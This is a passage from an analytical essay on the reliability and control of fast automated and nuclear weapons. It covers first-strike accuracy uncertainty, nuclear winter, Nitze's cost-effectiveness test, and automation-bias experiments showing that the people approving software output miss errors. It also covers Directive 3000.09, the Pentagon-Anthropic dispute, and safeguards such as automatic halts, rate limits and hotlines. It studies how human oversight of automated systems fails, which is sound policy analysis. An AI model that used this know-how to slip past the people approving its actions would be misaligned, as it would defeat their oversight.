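If warheads err independently, their errors average out over the 2,000 trials in a 2,000-warhead attack, but if they share an error, Bunn and Tsipis wrote, the attack provides "only a single trial" of it. Some other uncertainties also could not be removed in peacetime. For instance, nobody had exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion.

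Adding weapons also helped little in this case. If every factor except bias were unfavourable to the attacker, a third wave would raise the share of silos destroyed from 45 to 57 per cent. The Soviet Union would be using 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250.

But Bunn and Tsipis found a limit to their argument. They calculated that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, an attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some bad luck. Engineers can therefore overcome an unknown error if they know roughly how large it could be and build in enough margin, but that margin doesn't help a weapon aimed at a decoy.

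### Would the doubt restrain anyone?

Bunn and Tsipis argued that such uncertainty strongly deters attack, because an attacker risking its whole country must consider the worst plausible result as well as the likely one. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, had drawn the same conclusion in 1974, when he told senators in secret that neither side could acquire a first strike it could be confident in, and that he wanted the leaders of both countries to know this.

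The argument works only if leaders know it. The Soviet Union never attacked, but this is weak evidence that doubts about accuracy restrained it, because the warheads on American submarines were reason enough not to attack.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, examined who had these doubts. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much could be wrong with them. Outsiders who opposed the missiles also doubted them. Confidence was highest among people in between, who were committed to the programme and used the figures but didn't help produce them. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

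He based the pattern on interviews, not a measured survey, and Schlesinger is a clear exception to it. Still, the people who would order a disarming strike mostly use other people's figures. Planning software could make them even more confident if it displayed "95 per cent" with a margin that covered only random error. Bunn and Tsipis had already complained that officials quoted such results to two significant figures without the uncertainty, a practice they called "grotesquely misleading".

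Missiles can frighten a defender even when they are too uncertain for an attacker to trust, just as unreliable surveillance can. American planners assumed that Soviet missiles would work and used this assumption to justify a new missile, the MX, at an official price of $34 billion. The uncertainty therefore made the arms race more expensive, although it also made an attack less likely.

### Smoke over the winner's fields

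Even a strike that destroyed every launcher might harm the country that ordered it. Nuclear explosions in cities would start enormous fires, and the most intense could lift soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. It would block sunlight for years, and the cooling could ruin harvests far from the war. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that this "nuclear winter" made a first strike self-defeating. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists now call the idea "self-assured destruction".

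Sagan's main opponent was Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Teller did not rule out severe cooling but said that scientists knew too little to predict it. Ross finds the same division today, with university scientists mostly predicting severe effects and weapons-laboratory scientists doubting them. He sides with the university scientists and stresses that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. Ross accepts that neither group has been politically neutral.

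Both groups largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the climate substantially, but they disagree about how much soot would get there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, lists the main unknowns. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the Second World War, nobody knows how well rubble burns, and models are poor at predicting how high the smoke would rise. The uncertainty grows with each step. The review describes four possible wars, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but does not estimate the damage from any of them. It also leaves out radioactive fallout.

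Estimates of the death toll vary enormously. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announced an October 2026 lecture at Stanford by Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first proposed nuclear winter. It puts possible deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, but these deaths are much harder to predict. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. It was still working in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

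*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Soot blocks ultraviolet light, but it also heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets more of that light in. After a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot, the loss of ozone would matter more, and the three countries would have up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century despite taking no part in the fighting. After an American-Russian war that produced 150 million tonnes, the shade would matter more at first, and they would have up to 17,000 fewer deaths. Both numbers are tiny beside the likely deaths from famine, which the study leaves out.

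The danger to an attacker also depends on its targets. Many missile silos are in open country with little to burn, so a strike on silos alone might produce far less soot than the city fires in most studies. Self-assured destruction is a weaker argument against that kind of strike. The argument is stronger if the attacker also has to hit command posts, ports and airfields near cities, or if the enemy's survivors fire back and the war spreads. Even a strike on silos alone would harm many civilians. Bunn and Tsipis estimated 20 to 40 million civilian casualties from their hypothetical attack.

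Teller's point about uncertainty is little comfort to an attacker. If a leader thinks a strike has, say, a one in four chance of causing famine at home, then by that estimate it has the same chance of being Pyrrhic even if the enemy never fires back. Disrupted trade might also harm the attacker's country, even without much cooling. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that a limited exchange could raise food prices and disrupt water, power and finance far from the explosions.

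None of this harm depends on speed. A slow nuclear war that burned the same cities would put the same amount of soot into the air. Speed matters only if it makes such a war more likely or gives leaders less chance to stop it after the first explosions.

### Nitze's test

A country can also lose by winning an arms race, if each improvement costs it more than its rival pays to cancel it out. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, proposed a way to check for this in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* places the speech just before new arms talks with the Soviet Union, in which Reagan's planned missile shield was a central problem. Nitze said that any new defence must work, must be able to survive an attack and must be "cost effective at the margin". It passes this last test if:

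cost of stopping one more missile < cost of adding one more missile

If expanding a missile defence costs more than building the missiles to overcome it, the rival can build more missiles, and the defender spends more than the rival without becoming safer.

The test requires a figure that the defender may not have. The test record of the present American shield is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent for each interceptor. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping a missile, the defender would need two interceptors at the higher rate and seven at the lower, if misses are independent. Suppose an interceptor costs $20 million and an attacking missile $50 million. Stopping the missile would then cost either $40 million or $140 million, and nobody could say whether the defence had passed. If the attacker added ten convincing decoys at $1 million each, the defence would fail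 clearly, because even at the higher success rate it would need 22 interceptors, costing $440 million, against an attack costing $60 million. (The prices are illustrative.)

People disagreed about the costs from the start. The Heritage Foundation's mid-1980s paper *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that critics had underestimated what it would cost to defeat a shield. It cited an opposing Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as the shield. Nitze believed that American technology could not yet pass his test.

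In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) objects to using the test as a veto. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less, yet nobody rejects carriers for that reason alone. He adds that if a shield stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors cost more than the missiles.

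Nitze's test measures which side an arms race will drain faster, and Costlow is right that it doesn't measure what a defence is worth. Even to tell which side will drain faster, we also need to know how wealthy each side is. If defence costs five times as much as offence but the defender has 50 times as much to spend, the attacker will run out of money first. The United States could therefore afford to fail the test against North Korea, but probably not against China. Golden Dome can't yet be judged even by this looser standard, because the published cost estimates may describe different shields.

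Lem predicted that the arms race would ruin both sides, but he overlooked the role of wealth, even though in the same story he recalls a doctrine of economic attrition from one of his earlier novels: "The thin starve before the fat lose weight." If the race bankrupts the poorer side first, the richer side still wins, though the race may be wasteful for it.

### Can anyone tell victory from defeat?

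Lem claims that once a fraction of a second decided the fate of a city or a fleet, "victory had ceased to be distinguishable from defeat". His reason, that chance decides the outcome, doesn't support this. The winner may still be clear afterwards even if nobody could predict it, as with a coin toss. The claim also depends on the automatic retaliation that Lem calls the "dead man's revenge".

With that addition, his claim is nearly true of a war between large nuclear powers. A country that destroyed 340 of 400 launchers and then lost 40 cities would have beaten an enemy that lost everything, so one could still tell the winner from the loser. But it is hard to think of any gain that would be worth 40 cities.

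Limited wars with conventional weapons contradict him. In 1991 an American-led coalition with guided bombs and automated air defences drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks. A serious software error caused the Patriot failure at Dhahran, but it did not make the coalition's victory look like a defeat. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, but Yugoslav forces still withdrew from Kosovo. In both wars the losing side had no way to destroy the winners' cities.

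A conventional victory can be Pyrrhic for reasons unrelated to fast weapons. American forces brought down Iraq's government in about three weeks in 2003, then occupied the country for years. The occupation cost far more money than the invasion, and far more people died in it.

Even when both sides have nuclear weapons, victory isn't always Pyrrhic. India and Pakistan fought over mountain positions near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and India recovered most of the ground. India's government had ordered its aircraft not to cross the line that divides Kashmir, and the war stayed small. Leaders need time to set limits like these and to notice when their forces are about to break them. If automated forces had spread the fighting across that line and to nuclear bases before either government could react, India might have lost its cities in a war over a few mountain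 ridges.

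## What reduces the danger when full validation is out of reach?

A government that can't fully test a fast system can still limit the harm from undiscovered faults. It can restrict where the system works, slow it down, keep people able to stop it, and agree with rivals on what to do when something goes wrong. Most of these measures delay the system's response somewhat. The delay matters little in a strike on a building, but the crew of a ship under attack may not survive it. The numbers in the calculations below are again illustrative unless the text names a source.

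### Limits inside the system

Software can enforce its own operating limits. The Patriot computer at Dhahran, for example, could have counted its running hours and prompted the crew to restart it, which would have taken it out of action for about a minute. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to break off an engagement or request more operator input if it can't complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. But an enemy who learns these limits can attack from outside them.

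Independent sensors guard against a fault in any one of them. Requiring two sensors to agree means missing more real attacks, but adding a third and still requiring only two to agree prevents most of those misses. Suppose each sensor detects 95 per cent of real missiles and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods, and the sensors err independently. Two sensors that must agree would miss about 10 per cent of missiles and give a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of quiet periods. With three sensors, any two of which must agree, those figures would be about 0.7 per cent and 0.03 per cent.

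| Rule for raising the alarm | Real missiles detected | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 99% | 0.03% |

The third sensor costs money and may slow the system slightly. It helps only if the crew know that it is working, and the Gettysburg's sailors did not know that their identification equipment had failed. The directive's requirement that displays give operators "transparent feedback on system status" addresses this lack of awareness.

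A limit on the rate of action gives people time to notice a mistake before the system repeats it. Commanders can base the limit on how many targets their staff can check rather than how many the software can produce. If 20 reviewers work 12 hours each and a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can clear 480 targets a day. At that rate, the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken just over two days, and the attackers would have lost some surprise. A ship limited to firing four interceptors a minute could be sunk if eight missiles arrived at once. Engineers could instead limit only doubtful shots, such as those at an aircraft climbing along an airliner route.

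An automatic halt stops the system when there are signs that it has gone wrong. On the Gettysburg, nobody ordered a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Software that paused the launchers when a friendly pilot called for help would have acted sooner, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent the second shot. But an enemy could fake the call, so a halt that returns the decision to the crew is safer than one that switches the weapon off.

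Staged fielding exposes a new version to real use before the whole force depends on it. If a navy installs an update on ten of its 100 ships and waits 30 days, it gains 300 ship-days of experience. A fault that occurs on average once in 100 ship-days would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in that time, and one that occurs once in 1,000 would have only a 26 per cent chance. A fault triggered only by a massed attack would not appear without one, but if an attack came during the trial, the fault could disable only the ten updated ships. Meanwhile the other 90 ships go without the improvement, and the delay would not be worthwhile if the update corrected a fault as serious as the one in the Patriot's clock.

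The directive also requires that any change made after a weapon's first operational tests be checked to confirm that critical safety features still work. Changes to how the system can move between operating states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These rules suit software whose states engineers can list, which nobody can do for a large language model. Replacing one model with another therefore arguably requires the full test, which will rarely fit into the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models.

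### What an approving officer can catch

Militaries often respond to worries about software by saying that a person must approve its output. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this job, with discouraging results.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Experienced airline pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator.

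Adding a second person may not help. In a later experiment, two-person crews were as likely to make these errors as people working alone. Teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested 18 people on a task closer to war, deciding which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Reliable software sped up their decisions. But when mostly reliable software made a mistake, participants did worse if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee perfect recommendations to let users inspect the underlying data.

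In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly distrustful of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results support giving officers more than a short introductory course.

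Most of the people in these experiments were not soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Officers might be more careful, or more tired. People can also make mistakes other than trusting the machine. According to the Navy's inquiry, the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, instead attributes the misidentification to Aegis, and lists the case among deadly errors by automated systems with people notionally in the loop.

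An officer's approval protects people only if the officer has time, independent information and freedom to refuse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. An officer who can check fresh images and catches 80 per cent of the errors lets four through. An officer who sees only the software's own summary and catches 10 per cent lets 18 through, even though every strike in both cases was approved. Freedom to refuse is hard to measure, but the reports on Minab show why it matters. If they are right, commanders who wanted targets quickly bypassed warnings already on the screen, and a junior reviewer who raised the same doubts might also have been ignored. A military can make refusal easier by treating no reply as a refusal and by recording the name of anyone who overrides a warning. Both steps take staff time, and neither is practical when missiles are already approaching.

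### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate. It requires testing to match the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and leaves a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also says that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is reasonable, since a weapon that is never used cannot protect anyone. But without a maximum failure rate, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

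The larger gap is the directive's scope, which excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to leave out much decision-support software, including programs that draw up target lists. A House committee's draft defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

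The deputy secretary can waive the review by senior officials in cases of "urgent military need", but this waiver does not cover the directive's general testing requirements. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, so a revised text may already have replaced the 2023 requirements described here. The memorandum also ordered a review every year, which makes sense for such a fast-changing technology, but Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the rush. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops. He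 added that after such an accident a host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which gives an enemy a reason to provoke an accident. Gallego thus presents testing as a source of military strength, whereas its critics usually present it as a burden.

Congress has considered writing more of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's version would require ways to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The records could be the most useful part because investigators could use them to establish whether software, data or haste had caused a mistake, although they would not prevent the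 first one.

The forces these rules govern are also changing. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Who decides whether a model is reliable enough?

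Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's model Claude, got into a dispute with the company, partly over autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that when the company refused to drop these limits, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

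Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and thought they might one day be essential to national defence. The Pentagon said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose.

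The two sides therefore hardly contradicted each other on reliability. The Pentagon argued publicly that the law and its own policies, not a supplier, should set the limits. Both sides had some support, since a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, while a military knows the task and answers to elected leaders. Neither side published a measured rate of wrong targets. By the 3/p rule, showing that a model picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 realistic trials without an error, and the result would apply only to the model tested. Stronger models have appeared since, so the claim needs testing again for each of them.

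*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June memorandum also bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier that could switch off a model in wartime would be a single point of failure for every unit using it. But the ban leaves the military more firmly responsible for judging whether the models are reliable. Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the department's AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

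### Promises about nuclear launches

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
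| Britain and France | They will keep human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions (joint paper with the United States, 2022) |
| China | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (joint statement with the United States, 2024) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
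| Pakistan | It supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The exceptions are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but it does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

The American, British and French wording is the most useful because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. But a president who approves a launch after five minutes with a faulty warning would still keep the promise, and arguably so would the officer in the Perimeter bunker. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control", and the Arms Control Association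 reports that the major nuclear powers are holding no active talks on how to enforce it.

### More time, and someone to call

Taking missiles off high alert reduces the danger from false alarms by making launches slower. Crews could store warheads away from the missiles or fit a pin that stops the engines from igniting. If preparing a launch took a day, an error like the 33-minute alert of June 1980 would end long before anyone could act on it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took America's bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev soon did the same with about 500 missiles. No disaster followed, but the Cold War was ending and many of those missiles were already due to be retired.

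The usual objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. Suppose each side can re-arm 20 missiles a day and one starts secretly two days early. It would have 40 missiles ready while its rival had none. That lead could terrify a country that relied on those missiles, but it would matter much less to one with hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea. De-alerting is therefore safest for countries that could survive a first strike and of little use to those under the most pressure to fire early. Every country can take a milder step. NTI's *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) recommends changing nuclear policies to give commanders as much time as possible to evaluate a situation before they consider using the weapons.

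Hotlines help leaders explain an accident before the other side responds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline costs almost nothing, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call would also be too slow to interrupt an exchange between machines that lasts seconds.

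The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of a nuclear accident or of unidentified objects on their warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. But the country that receives such a notice may fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

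In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had a military hotline, but India did not admit the error until two days later. Their agreement to announce missile tests covered only ballistic missiles. Pakistan did not retaliate, but an automated defence might have struck back before India explained. Governments could extend agreements to announce missile tests so that they also cover malfunctioning autonomous weapons. But a government would then have to reveal an embarrassing fault, and a suspicious rival might not believe it.

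### Two more years of talks in Geneva

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an autonomous-weapons agreement to begin by 2026, but a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without starting them. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations, but the forum decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

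*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened on the last morning. At about two o'clock, it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold, who works with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). However, his account of the final night mostly describes Russian objections. It is still not settled whether the eventual text will be binding.

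Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia still uses.

### If the other side cheats, or is simply faster

Their decision reflects the best objections to restraint, which are harder to answer for software than for mines. Inspectors can find a minefield, but a military can change its software after they leave. The 1994 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries had the same weakness, because nobody could check compliance and crews could reload the old targets within minutes.

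Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that agreements to restrict AI are difficult to verify and recommends limits that a country imposes on itself. A country can also adopt many of the measures above on its own. For example, a Patriot crew benefits from being able to recognise its own side's aircraft whether or not the enemy has taken the same care. Where rivals do need to check each other, they can choose rules about physical objects, such as warheads in storage. Such rules would not cover most of what makes an autonomous drone dangerous, so limits on drones would remain largely difficult to verify.

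Being slower will make a side lose some fights but not others. A check makes a military miss a target only when it takes longer than the time available. If a mobile missile launcher stays in view for ten minutes and a weapon needs eight to reach it, a one-minute check still leaves time to hit the launcher, but a three-minute check lets it escape. If one target in 20 is this short-lived, a three-minute check on every target loses 5 per cent of the strikes, though these may be the ones that matter most. The commander could give those targets to a separate, better-staffed team for a shorter check and keep the longer check for the rest.

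In jamming and close-range drone combat, even one minute may be too long to wait for a commander's approval. The commander can instead set limits before the fighting starts, for example by letting drones attack only armoured vehicles, inside one valley, for the next hour. The drones can still act quickly, and a fault can do harm only in that valley during that hour. But the limits protect civilians only if the commander knows who is in the valley, and an enemy can avoid the drones by staying out of it.
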